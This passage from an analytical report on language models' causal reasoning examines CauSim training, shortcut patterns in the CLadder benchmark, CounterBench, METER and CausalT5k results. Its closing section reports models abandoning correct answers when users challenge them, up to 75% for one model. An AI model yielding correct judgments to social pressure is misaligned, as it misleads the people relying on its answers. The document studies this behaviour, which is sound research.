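In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) used a language model to generate training problems, then tested the training on problems from other sources. The language model writes a small causal system as a computer program, one variable at a time, and the researchers run the program to get the correct answers. The variables have meaningless names and take a limited number of values. Each question includes the whole program and asks what would happen if someone set a variable to a new value, or what would have happened in an observed case if someone had done so.

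To answer the second kind of question, the model has to infer which hidden inputs could have produced the observed case, change the variable in question, and recalculate everything that depends on it. An answer counts as correct only if every variable in it is right, so large systems are hard for the same reason as the ten-token answers discussed earlier.

Astorga and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model without a reasoning mode. They had it attempt the training questions and fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions, starting with two-variable systems and working up to eight variables. The table gives the share of correct answers on new problems. The figures for medical systems described in ordinary language are averages over ten system sizes.

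| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New programs with nonsense names | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| Programs about medicine | 18.3% | 31.1% |
| Medical systems described in ordinary language | 12.3% | 30.9% |
| School mathematics problems rewritten as programs | 33.1% | 39.6% |
| Asia network | 4.0% | 15.5% |
| Cancer network | 6.5% | 11.5% |
| Survey network | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| School mathematics problems in incomplete prose | 13.8% | 19.4% |

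The first three tests come from the same generator as the training problems, and the other five come from other sources. Asia (the small graph about lung disease from the memorisation tests) and the other two networks are standard examples that the researchers turned into programs of the same kind.

The result for ordinary language is the best sign that the model learned more than a format. The model had trained only on program code, yet on the written descriptions it beat the 19.4% scored by a copy trained on written descriptions of nonsense systems. A copy trained on code first and then on text scored 34.4%.

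Only about half of the trained model's gain on nonsense programs carried over to medical programs, although the notation was the same and only the subject and the systems had changed. The trained model scored lower on the medical programs than on the nonsense ones, while all four untrained models in the comparison scored higher on them. GPT-5.5, one of the untrained models, scored 60.9% on the medical programs and 44.7% on the nonsense ones.

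On the outside problems, accuracy rose by between 4.5 and 11.5 percentage points, and the trained model still failed most of the time. Each network supplied only 200 questions about a single system, so the gain on Asia was from 8 correct answers to 31. On the mathematics problems in program form, accuracy on counterfactual questions rose from 23.1% to 36.4%, but accuracy on interventions rose only from 14.1% to 15.8%. Since the counterfactual questions include an intervention as a step, a general improvement in causal reasoning should have helped with both.

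Another measurement suggests that the training improved consistency more than it added a new ability. When the models could answer each outside question several times and needed only one correct attempt, the base model did almost as well as the trained one, scoring 22.0% against 23.5% on Asia and 59.5% against 62.3% on the mathematics problems. The base model could therefore already solve most of the problems that the trained model could, but it found the right answer less often. Better consistency is still valuable in practice. Lucky guesses can also count as successes under this measure, so it doesn't prove that the training taught nothing new.

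The results also depended on which systems the model was trained on. In a separate experiment, Astorga and colleagues trained copies of the model on simple systems that a program had generated using fixed logical rules. On counterfactual versions of the mathematics problems, these copies improved from 25.4% to about 31%, close to the 33.0% reached by a copy trained on the language model's systems. They didn't improve on Asia, where the copy trained on the language model's systems rose from 6% to 23%. A fully general skill should depend less on the training systems.

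The researchers caution in an appendix that high accuracy on causal questions doesn't show that a model has learned causal mechanisms, because templates and other shortcuts may be enough to answer them correctly.

### Telling a skill from a learned format

Correct answers to reworded questions show that a model doesn't need the exact wording, but not that it has a skill, because rewording leaves the calculation unchanged. A model could pass every rewording test that Chen and colleagues ran by learning to identify seven types of question and which formula goes with each. Students often begin the same way, and this knowledge is useful for questions of those types.

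A harder test would change the parts of the problem that determine the correct answer. In the congestion example, the examiner could ask whether appearance would have been *less* likely to be high. A model that follows the question would change its answer, but one that has learned "positive difference means yes" might not. The examiner could also keep the numbers and reverse an arrow, as in the two hospital stories. The fine-tuned models of 2023 failed a much easier test, in which the correct answer stayed the same.

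The source of the problems also matters, because problems from the same generator share its patterns, however they are worded. Astorga and colleagues went further than Chen and colleagues in checking for this, and found that most of the improvement didn't carry over. Work that fine-tunes models on CLadder, another benchmark of generated causal questions, needs the same check.

A model trained on one of this section's three sets of problems could be tested on the other two, but neither training study tried this. In Corr2Cause, the model must work out which causal arrows follow from a list of independences. Chen and colleagues' questions require a probability, and Astorga and colleagues' programs require the state of a whole system after a change. The three sets share the principles of causal inference but differ in wording, notation and type of answer. If training on one clearly raised scores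 on the other two, the improvement would be unlikely to come from learning a format.

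## CLadder from 2023 to 2026

CLadder has scores for models from GPT-4 to those of mid-2026. Over that period, the top score on Epoch's capability index rose by about 36 points. Zhijing Jin, who also led the work on Corr2Cause, published CLadder with colleagues in 2023. Unlike Corr2Cause, CLadder gives the model the causal structure and the probabilities it needs to work out the answer.

GPT-4 scored about 62% on CLadder in 2023, and GPT-5.5 scored almost 95% in 2026. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and three colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst argue that the newer models most likely learned superficial patterns from CLadder questions in their training data. The researchers have strong evidence that such patterns exist but much weaker evidence that the models rely on them, and some of their own figures are evidence against that reliance.

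### How CLadder makes its questions

A program writes every question. It chooses a causal graph with a few true-or-false variables, a story that gives the variables names, a set of probabilities and one of ten question types. It then calculates the correct answer, which is always yes or no, and uses templates to turn everything into English. Because the program can produce new questions at will, a model can't simply memorise the test. Clarke's team generated 9,866 new ones:

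| Question type | What it asks | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal probability | Is an event more likely than not? | 1,200 |
| Correlation | Is the event more likely where another has been observed? | 1,200 |
| Explaining away | Among cases with the same effect, does one cause make the other less likely? | 1,200 |
| Average treatment effect | Would bringing about one event make another more likely? | 1,200 |
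| Backdoor adjustment | Should an analyst compare all cases together or group by group? | 74 |
| Collider bias | Does a correlation among selected cases mean that one event affects the other? | 432 |
| Effect on the treated | Where the event happened, would the outcome have been less likely without it? | 1,200 |
| Natural direct effect | Does the event matter apart from its influence on a third variable? | 1,200 |
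| Natural indirect effect | Does it matter through that third variable? | 1,200 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | Under fixed rules, would the outcome have occurred if one event had been different? | 960 |

Marginal probability and correlation are on the first rung of Pearl's ladder, the average treatment effect is on the second, and the last three types are on the third.

Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, reproduce an item about a couple and their alarm clock. The husband affects both the wife and the clock, and the wife affects the clock. The item gives these chances that the alarm rings:

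| | Wife doesn't set it | Wife sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband doesn't set it | 8% | 54% |
| Husband sets it | 41% | 86% |

The wife sets the alarm 74% of the time if the husband doesn't, and 24% of the time if he does. The question is whether the husband would positively affect the clock "if we disregard the mediation effect through wife". To answer it, one keeps the wife behaving as she does when he leaves the alarm alone, and changes only what he does:

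direct effect = 0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) = 0.32

The answer is yes. A sister question asks about the effect through the wife. Here the husband's own action stays fixed and only her behaviour changes:

indirect effect = (0.24 − 0.74) × (0.54 − 0.08) = −0.23

The answer is no, because she is much less likely to set the alarm when he does.

The format makes the first question easier than the formula suggests. In both columns of the table, the alarm is more likely to ring if the husband sets it, so the weights can't change the answer. Someone who notices this has reasoned correctly without calculating anything. A program that learned to compare two particular numbers might give the same answer for a much worse reason, and it would get the same score.

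Some versions of CLadder use nonsense words or stories that contradict common sense. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* called CLadder perhaps the most advanced causal benchmark of its time, but warned that a model might still answer from what it already knew about the direction of an effect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each question supplies all the information needed to answer it, so CLadder never tests whether a model can tell if the evidence justifies any causal conclusion.

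### Why GPT-4 has two scores

Clarke and colleagues report a score of 71.0% for GPT-4, nine points higher than Jin's team reported in 2023. Some of this gap comes from the mix of questions. Backdoor adjustment and collider bias questions make up 5% of the new set, compared with 17% (1,747 of about 10,100) of the older set that Xu and colleagues used. GPT-4 is weak on both types, scoring 37.8% on the new set's backdoor questions and 62.5% on its collider questions. If the two types had their old weight, its overall score would fall to between 66% and 70%, depending on how the 1,747 questions divide between them.

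That accounts for one to five of the nine points. The version of GPT-4 and the wording of the prompt may explain the rest. The choice of stories probably doesn't explain it, because Jin's team found that using nonsense words made almost no difference.

GPT-4o shows a similar gap, scoring 70.6% on the new questions but 61% in *CausalEval* (2024), a survey that includes test results from early 2025. That 61% comes from 100 questions, so it could easily be off by ten points. In any case, a chart that began with 62% in 2023 and ended with the new scores would exaggerate the improvement by nine points. The comparisons below use only the new questions unless otherwise noted.

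### The series beside the capability index

| Model | CLadder, no reasoning mode | CLadder, reasoning mode | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | – | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | – | 127 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% | below 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% | below 162.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% | 161.1 |

GPT-4o's index value comes from Anthropic's version of the index. The upper limit for GPT-5.2 is the record later set by GPT-5.4 Pro, and the upper limit for GPT-5.5 is the record later set by Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI uses each model's best result across reasoning settings, so it is fairer to compare the index with the reasoning column.

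Both measures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but they diverge after that. *CausalEval* reports CLadder scores of 89% for o1 and 92.2% for o3-mini, against a human baseline of 94.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol is 18 points above o1's 142.7 on Epoch AI's index but less than five points above o1 on CLadder. The CLadder gap is approximate because the question sets differ. Still, most of the gain on CLadder seems to have come when reasoning models arrived, and the benchmark has been close to saturation since early 2025.

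Small differences between the top scores mean little. GPT-5.5 beats the newer GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.2 points, but 1.1 of those points come from the 432 collider items, on which GPT-5.5 gets 94.5% right and Sol gets 69.7%. The same items account for about half of the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 in reasoning mode.

### What reasoning mode adds

Reasoning mode raises GPT-5.5's CLadder score by 13 points. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol gains the same amount over GPT-4 after three years of development. Memorised patterns alone can't easily explain the gain from reasoning, because GPT-5.5 has the same training, including any CLadder questions it has seen, whether or not it writes out its steps. If it were mostly recognising patterns, the extra steps should add little.

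DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as V3, which allows a similar comparison. In *CausalEval*, V3 got 62% of CLadder questions right, or 76% when prompted to write out its steps, and R1 got 92%. The two models share their pretraining, so CLadder questions in the pretraining text can't explain the gap. But DeepSeek could have used causal puzzles when it trained R1 to reason, and nobody outside the company can check.

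Much of the gain isn't specifically causal. About five of the 13 points GPT-5.5 gained come from questions on marginal probability, correlation and explaining away, which concern only what someone would observe. These require arithmetic but no notion of intervention. Another four points come from questions about effects that require probabilities, such as the direct effect in the alarm item, where better arithmetic also helps.

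The remaining four points come mainly from collider bias and deterministic counterfactuals, which need no arithmetic. GPT-5.5's score on deterministic counterfactuals rose from 70.1% to 94.0%. These questions resemble Pearl's firing squad example, where one has to undo an event and follow the consequences through fixed rules. This gain is the most direct evidence in the series that reasoning mode improved some part of causal reasoning.

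The benefit also doesn't extend to every kind of causal question. In *CausalEval*, o3-mini scored 79.6% on e-CARE, a set of everyday cause-and-effect questions, and 32.2% on CRAB, which covers long news stories. GPT-4o with written steps scored higher on both, at 90% and 42%, but it answered only 100 questions from each set. Writing out steps seems to help most when the question provides a definite structure for the computation.

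### The patterns in the questions

Many of CLadder's questions about average treatment effects give two probabilities, the chance of the outcome without the event and with it, then ask whether bringing about the event would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers gives the answer, and this is the correct method when there is no confounder. But Clarke and colleagues found that comparing the first two numbers correctly answers nearly all of these questions, including some with as many as seven probabilities. The generator evidently produces few cases in which that comparison misleads, so a model rarely loses marks for skipping the adjustment for confounders.

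Other answers are fixed in advance. If X and Y both cause V and have no other link, X can't affect Y whatever the probabilities are, so every question about the treatment effect of X on Y in this graph has the same answer. For collider-bias questions, the program doesn't use the graph or the numbers. The official answer is always "no" to questions about whether X affects Y and "yes" to questions about whether it doesn't.

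To measure how well such regularities predict the answers, the team trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It received only features of each question, such as its length, the first, second and last probabilities, some of their products, and whether certain words appeared, and not the full text. The team trained it on nine tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this with a different tenth each time until every question had been tested. It answered 86.8% of the questions correctly, more than GPT-5.5 did without reasoning.

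Language models can also learn the patterns. Four open-weight models, which had probably seen little or none of CLadder, scored between 52% and 64% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 2,000 published questions, all four scored above 80% on the new questions, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as one ten times its size. Clarke's team takes this as a sign of surface learning, because a bigger model should have an advantage on a task that requires reasoning.

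CLadder could easily have been in the training data of newer commercial models. Copies are in many public repositories, and more than 20 other studies have used the data. Clarke's team also cites a group that saw o4-mini produce CLadder-style output without being asked for it, which suggests the model had been exposed to the benchmark.

All of this makes a high score on CLadder weak evidence of causal reasoning. A result in the high eighties needs no causal reasoning whatsoever, so any claim about reasoning has to rest on something other than the overall score. (An earlier study of simple text features had placed CLadder among the benchmarks least open to such shortcuts, so the problem is easy to miss.)

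### Do the models make the forest's mistakes?

That a shortcut exists doesn't mean that a model takes it. If GPT-5.5 relied on the same patterns as the random forest, it should do well and badly on the same questions. The new scores by question type allow a comparison:

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100% | 62.5% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
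| Effect on the treated | 99.0% | 74.3% | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Marginal probability | 93.8% | 62.9% | 82.8% | 98.9% |
| Explaining away | 92.2% | 72.8% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| Correlation | 90.4% | 63.2% | 70.5% | 94.2% |
| Natural indirect effect | 81.5% | 63.9% | 79.0% | 93.3% |
| Natural direct effect | 81.2% | 69.5% | 80.2% | 89.6% |
| Backdoor adjustment | 62.2% | 37.8% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
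| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 67.1% | 70.1% | 94.0% |

The forest does no better than chance on deterministic counterfactuals, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning answers 94% of them correctly. One reason may be that nine of the forest's features describe probabilities, which these questions don't contain. But a second forest, which used a numerical summary of the whole text, was hardly more accurate, at 51.7%.

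The overall figures also imply that GPT-5.5 with reasoning uses something the forest doesn't have. The forest gets about 1,300 of the 9,866 questions wrong, and GPT-5.5 gets about 520 wrong. Even if all of GPT-5.5's errors were on questions the forest also got wrong, it would still have answered 60% of those 1,300 correctly.

A model that does well on CLadder could still be relying on a better set of patterns. The four fine-tuned models scored above 94% overall, and deterministic counterfactuals make up almost a tenth of the questions. A model that guessed on those would have needed nearly 99% on everything else to score that high. So the fine-tuned models had probably learned to answer many of these counterfactuals too, from training that rewarded only the final "yes" or "no". They may have learned how consequences follow from rules, or a richer pattern in the wording.

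The collider items are a good test of whether a model was exposed to CLadder in training, because their pattern is the easiest in the benchmark and the forest learned it perfectly. A model that had absorbed CLadder's regularities should have learned this one early, yet every OpenAI model without reasoning scored between 50% and 73%. Even with reasoning, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 58.6% and 69.7%. These low scores also reflect poorly on the models' causal reasoning, since the stated graph shows that neither variable affects the other.

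The wording may explain part of this failure. Half the scores are near 50%, which would make sense if models answered "no" to both forms of the question. That answer is defensible for the form that asks whether a correlation among selected cases means that X does not affect Y. The official answer is "yes", but strictly speaking the graph, not the correlation, is what rules out an effect. Separate scores for the two wordings would show whether models did answer this way.

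On questions about the effect on the treated, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all score between 88.3% and 88.6% with reasoning, while the forest scores 99.0%. Three models of different strength would be unlikely to score so similarly if their errors were independent. Perhaps their answers differ from the answer key on the same questions. The congestion example, which also concerned the effect on the treated, had an odd sign convention. If CLadder has the same convention, the forest would have learned it from the key, and GPT-5.5's overall score would be up to 1.4 points too low.

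The exposure theory does not easily explain the scores of two other models in the series. The version of GPT-4 that Clarke's team tested dates from June 2023, before CLadder came out, so exposure to the benchmark cannot explain its 71%. GPT-5.6 Luna, which shares a version number with Sol, scored 66.7%, below GPT-4. If Luna's training data resembled Sol's, it learned very little from exposure. In the fine-tuning experiment, by contrast, small models learned the patterns as readily as large ones. This may be because they were trained for five rounds on CLadder questions alone, which is far more concentrated exposure than a few copies scattered through a huge body of text.

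In CLadder's published "easy" split, effects have a consistent direction in each everyday story, so knowing the story is often enough to know the answer. The "hard" split reverses these directions. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.2% on the easy split, 94.5% on the hard split, 94.1% with nonsense words and 95.2% with stories that contradict common sense. It could not have scored this well on both the easy and hard splits by matching each story to a fixed answer.

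### Which questions survive the removals

In the experiment that looks most damaging, Clarke and colleagues deleted the causal graph from the questions, then the sentence that describes a closed world without other factors, then both. Accuracy across five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The team concludes that the models ignore information essential to formal causal reasoning.

But most of the questions can be answered without the deleted text. Questions about marginal probability, correlation and explaining away make up 36% of the set, and they depend only on observed frequencies, which the numbers provide. Another 24% ask about direct and indirect effects. In the alarm item, the question mentions the "mediation effect through wife", so a reader can reconstruct the graph from the question and the list of probabilities. The generator also tends to supply the numbers its solution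 needs, which reveals which variables to adjust for.

Questions about the average treatment effect and the effect on the treated make up another 24%. Without the graph, nobody can prove that the answer is right, because there might be a hidden confounder. Someone forced to say yes or no would reasonably assume that there isn't one, and would usually match the answer key. The graph is most clearly indispensable for the 74 questions on backdoor adjustment, which are less than 1% of the set. A model that reasoned well should therefore lose little accuracy when the graph is removed, but so should a model that relied on shortcuts, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

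The second round deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them. Clarke's team expected accuracy to fall to 50%, because no one could calculate the answers any more, but it stayed between 61% and 71%.

Again, the expectation is too strict. Deleting a probability doesn't change the answers to the deterministic counterfactual, collider and backdoor questions, which make up 15% of the set. If models kept their usual accuracy on these and guessed on everything else, they would score 2.5 to 6.5 points above chance overall, depending on whether they used reasoning.

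They also don't have to guess blindly on the rest, because a yes-or-no question often has a likely answer even when the exact value can't be calculated. Suppose a question asks whether an event is more likely than not, and gives its probability as 20% without X and 40% with X, but doesn't say how common X is. The overall probability must lie between 20% and 40%, so the answer is no. If all three probabilities were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best strategy without knowing how common X is would be right about 85% of the time.

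A similar strategy works for treatment effects. Suppose the outcome occurs in 80% of cases with the event, and the rate without the event is missing. The missing rate is probably below 80%, so the best answer is that the event makes the outcome more likely. Under the same assumption about how the numbers arise, this strategy would be right 75% of the time. CLadder doesn't draw its numbers this way, so both figures only illustrate how well such guessing can work.

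With all probabilities removed, a model can still use the graph for some questions, such as those where X and Y affect only V and not each other. For others it can use common sense, since the new test set is built on everyday stories. For example, a model can know without any percentages that setting an alarm makes it more likely to ring. CLadder was supposed to exclude this kind of causal knowledge, but it is not a trick learned from the generator. When the probabilities are present, GPT-5.5 follows them even if they contradict common sense, scoring 95.2% on stories where they do.

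The experiment mainly shows how models answer when they can't calculate. It would be more informative if models could also answer "there isn't enough information", because choosing yes or no for a question with no determinate answer would then show a real fault. Reporting the scores for each question type as numbers would also help.

Clarke's team also deleted single words from questions and asked the same question 100 times. In one case, GPT-5.2 was always right until the team deleted "hard" from "hard-working", and then it was almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question with other variable names, it was right only 8% of the time before any deletion.

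The questions in this experiment were about marginal probability, and the model appears to have answered them without reasoning mode. GPT-5.2 gets 74.9% of such questions right without reasoning mode and 99.1% when it can write out its steps. If it scores 99.1%, there can't be many questions like the one it got wrong 92 times out of 100. The immediate answers are brittle, but that brittleness may not carry over to the reasoning scores, which are the ones that matter for the claim of progress.

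### The CounterBench puzzle

A model that had learned to reason about causes should also do well on causal questions from another benchmark. CounterBench contains counterfactual questions about invented things, phrased much like CLadder's. Every OpenAI model that Clarke and colleagues tested on it scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning (50.3%), while the random forest scored 79.1%.

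The team reads this as proof that success on CLadder doesn't generalise. Yet the fine-tuned models, which had definitely learned CLadder's patterns, scored between 59% and 72% on CounterBench after 4,000 training questions, so the patterns evidently help there. If the OpenAI models owed their CLadder scores to the same patterns, they should have scored above chance on CounterBench too. Clarke's team acknowledges that the OpenAI models don't seem to use the features that the forest and the fine-tuned models share, but doesn't conclude that this weakens the case for exposure.

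The result is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. CounterBench also found that most models scored close to chance when asked directly. But GPT-4o rose from 52.8% to 75.8% when prompted to reason causally, and to about 90% with a method that leads the model through repeated steps and lets it backtrack. Since a 2024 model could answer most of the questions with guidance, it would be odd if GPT-5.5, reasoning on its own, could only guess.

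The ranking of GPT-5.5 and the forest also reverses between the two benchmarks. On CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, the questions most similar to CounterBench's, GPT-5.5 scores 94.0% and the forest 48.6%. Clarke's team writes that the forest "transfers", which implies that it was trained only on CLadder, but it had learned nothing useful from these questions to transfer.

Models' errors might come more from misunderstanding the questions than from lacking an ability. Some CounterBench items state that two events "together cause" a third. If only one of the two occurs, the third doesn't follow if "together" means that both are necessary, but it does if each can cause it alone and they just happen to act jointly. Even "A causes B" leaves open whether B could occur without A. A model that uses a different convention from the answer key will get whole groups of questions wrong even if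 it reasons validly from its own interpretation.

A model that gives nearly the same answer to every question would also score near 50% if the answer key is evenly balanced, and accuracy alone can't distinguish this from guessing. Clarke's team asked for one-word answers, which would handicap models without a reasoning mode but shouldn't stop GPT-5.5 from working the problem out first. The share of "yes" answers, and the scores after adding a sentence that defines "cause", would probably show why the scores are near 50%. Until someone reports them, the CounterBench result deserves little weight as evidence either way.

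### Altered CLadder questions

Xu and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, changed CLadder's questions instead of deleting parts of them. They left out the questions on backdoor adjustment and collider bias and translated the remaining 8,365 into short computer programs. The programs reproduced the official value in all but 60 cases. This is some evidence that the answer key is correct, but the team built the programs with CLadder's own formulas, so a mistake in a formula would affect both the programs and the key.

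The team then added irrelevant facts to some questions and changed a probability in others, with a sentence such as "Suppose the probability is 25% instead". A program calculated the new answers. Changing a probability lowered accuracy by roughly 20% compared with the original questions, while adding irrelevant facts lowered it less. The models were from the Phi, Llama and GPT families, dated from early 2025 or earlier, and were prompted to answer only "yes" or "no".

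A drop of that size suggests that the models relied on the questions' familiar form. It is less clear that they failed to take the new number into account. In the alarm item, the change raises the chance that the alarm rings when nobody sets it from 8% to 25%:

direct effect = 0.26 × (0.41 − 0.25) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) = 0.28

The answer is still yes, and would be even if the new figure were 100%, so a model could ignore the added sentence and be right. In another published example, about the indirect effect, the change moves the result from −0.29 to −0.21, so the answer stays no. If many altered questions are like these two, the scores probably fell because the added sentence confusingly contradicts an earlier one.

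Longer questions might also be harder simply because they take more steps. Xu's team checked this on school mathematics problems and found that models did worse on altered problems than on original ones with the same number of steps, so length wasn't the main cause there. The team didn't repeat the check on CLadder or publish CLadder results for models as recent as GPT-5.5.

### Questions that would separate the explanations

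The random forest's patterns can't fully explain the best scores, and the gain from reasoning mode is hard to attribute to exposure. Neither finding proves that the models use a valid causal method. GPT-5.5 may have a valid method for each of the ten question types, or it may have learned a larger set of cues that happens to cover them.

Clarke and colleagues suggest three remedies: a generator realistic enough that its patterns would also be useful in the real world, a generator kept secret, or a simple trained model as a baseline for every result. The baseline requires the least work, and it would be more useful if researchers also reported each language model's accuracy on only the questions the baseline gets wrong.

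They could also write questions in which no quick comparison works. In the alarm item, they could lower the chance that the alarm rings when both spouses set it from 86% to 30%. The husband's action would then make the alarm more likely to ring if his wife leaves it alone and less likely if she sets it, so the answer would depend on how often she sets it when he doesn't. If she does so 74% of the time, the direct effect is −0.09 and the answer is no, but at 30% the effect is +0.16 and the answer is yes. The story, the graph and the four ringing probabilities are the same in both versions, so a model that compares ringing probabilities without weighting them will get one of the two wrong.

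## Causal claims in ordinary language

A CLadder question includes its causal structure and probabilities, but a news article or a colleague's proposal usually doesn't. The reader has to find the causal claim, work out what supports it and decide whether that support is enough. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test language models on this task.

### One passage, three rungs

Benchmarks usually use different stories for different rungs of Pearl's ladder, so a lower score on a higher rung may only mean that its stories were harder. *METER* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) avoids this by using the same passage for all three rungs. It has 4,145 passages, each with three five-option multiple-choice questions. One passage describes a patient whose heart muscle died over four hours while a blocked artery went untreated. The model must identify what cut off the blood supply, predict what would happen if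 doctors performed a procedure to reopen the artery, and judge whether less muscle would have died if staff had found the blockage at the initial screening.

Unlike Pearl's association, the lowest level requires a model to identify a cause that the text states or implies. To stop models from answering from memory, Li and colleagues kept a cause-effect pair only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a large Qwen3 model all identified no causal link between the two without the passage. The table shows accuracy with no worked examples in the prompt.

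| | Stated cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The three strongest models lose about 20 points from the lowest level to the highest, while people lose five. Since people do so well, ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys can't explain most of the models' drop.

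The two Qwen3 models are relevant to the 2024 dispute about scaling. The larger one is no better at finding stated causes, but it is 18 points better at both interventions and counterfactuals. Progress at the frontier looks slower. Gemini 3 Pro came out 18 months after GPT-4o and scores about 26 points higher on the capability index, yet it closed only about a quarter of the gap between GPT-4o and people on counterfactuals. The filter may have contributed to this, because it removed the pairs that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could link from background knowledge, and newer models may be able to link more pairs this way.

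Li and colleagues sorted the wrong options into four kinds, which lets them see how models fail. Converted from percentages into approximate counts, the errors of Gemini 3 Flash look like this:

| Wrong answer chosen | Stated cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but irrelevant fact | 193 | 204 | 230 |
| Claim the passage doesn't support | 122 | 438 | 705 |
| Claim that contradicts the passage or question | 51 | 172 | 367 |
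| Cause and effect reversed | 57 | 139 | 93 |

Irrelevant facts are the main cause of error at the lowest level. They distract the model about as much at higher levels, but there it also chooses many more answers that go beyond the passage or contradict it. Li and colleagues call this a loss of faithfulness to the context.

Some of these errors are only loosely related to causal reasoning. In the heart example, one unsupported answer is that the procedure will restore blood flow and cut mortality by 50%. The restored blood flow follows from the passage, but nothing in it supports the 50% figure. A model that chooses this answer has read carelessly, but it may still have the mechanism right. The contradictions are more worrying, because a model that answers that just as much muscle would have died after early detection has failed to carry the imagined change through to its effect.

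### Claims that deserve a yes and claims that deserve a no

METER's questions always have a definite answer in the passage. In *CausalT5k*, Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether a claim is warranted. Their 5,147 stories cover eight kinds of sound evidence, such as randomised trials and lotteries, and ten kinds of trap, such as confounding and reverse causation.

In one story, golfers who use a particular brand of ball get better scores, but they also tend to have more experience and train harder. The association between using the ball and scoring better is real. Whether the ball improves anyone's score is a question about intervention. If experience and training explained the whole difference, the association would be the same, but switching to that ball would not improve a golfer's score.

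A good answer therefore identifies experience and training as possible confounders, specifies the missing comparison (equally skilled players randomly assigned to different balls), and does not endorse the claim without it. "More research is needed" earns no credit because it would apply to any story.

A model that endorses the ball has answered a second-rung question with first-rung evidence. Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, call this "rung collapse". Geng and colleagues measured it on 1,360 stories in which an association makes a false or unproven claim tempting:

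| Model | Accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.5% |

Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell by almost four fifths from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. But the right answer was always "no", so a model that rejected every causal claim would have got a perfect score.

A smaller test with 100 stories, half of them containing valid causal claims, helps check for this. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 both accepted 90% of the valid claims, so the improvement in OpenAI's models probably doesn't come from a growing tendency to reject claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 60% and Claude 3.5 Haiku only 40%. Haiku denied that striking a match had caused it to light, on the grounds that oxygen was also necessary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low rate in the table is also less reliable because Geng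 and colleagues used that model to help vet the stories.

The wording of the prompt matters about as much as the model. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, reran Llama 3.3 with updated prompts, and its rate fell from 15.1% to 3.8%. (Geng worked on all three papers, so they don't confirm one another independently.)

Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. In one case, the claim is that Germany's hyperinflation of the early 1920s resulted from printing money to cover government deficits. All six models agreed with the claim and gave historically accurate accounts. The official answer is that the claim is invalid, because the story offers no comparison with what would have happened under another policy. The story about the match offers no comparison either, yet its official answer is "yes". History cases make up about one in twelve of the benchmark's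 cases, but 33 of the 42 in which at least four of the six models were marked wrong. GPT-5.2 made only about 50 errors, so questionable official answers like this one could account for many of them.

The same problem affects the counterfactual stories, where a model can answer "valid", "invalid" or "conditional". GPT-4 Turbo got 71.5% of a 200-story sample right, while the much newer GPT-5.2 got only 59.5%. In one story, Bob pressed a button and a machine beeped. GPT-5.2 would not say that the machine would have stayed silent if he hadn't, because the machine might have had a timer. This is excessive hedging according to the answer key, but it would be proper caution by the standard used for hyperinflation. The 12-point drop may therefore reflect a change in how much the models assume, so it is poor evidence that causal reasoning got worse.

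### Having an ability and using it

Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates, and national wealth plausibly explains both. When GPT-4o was given this example, it acknowledged that wealth drives both variables but didn't account for this when it concluded that the evidence "weakly supports a positive relationship".

Geng and colleagues report that this is common. Five models named the flaw in 77% to 91% of 1,000 stories, but in about half of all the stories the final answer didn't reflect it. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rates of rung collapse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only 1.5% of the claims in one experiment, but in 55% of the stories in the other, it named a flaw and then failed to act on it. The scoring or the prompts must have differed greatly, so the 55% shouldn't be read as the share of claims the model wrongly believes.

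Social pressure exposes the gap between ability and use more clearly. Geng and colleagues let models judge 304 stories and then challenged their answers:

| Model | Right at first | Right after the challenge | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 37.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 27.3% | 75.2% |
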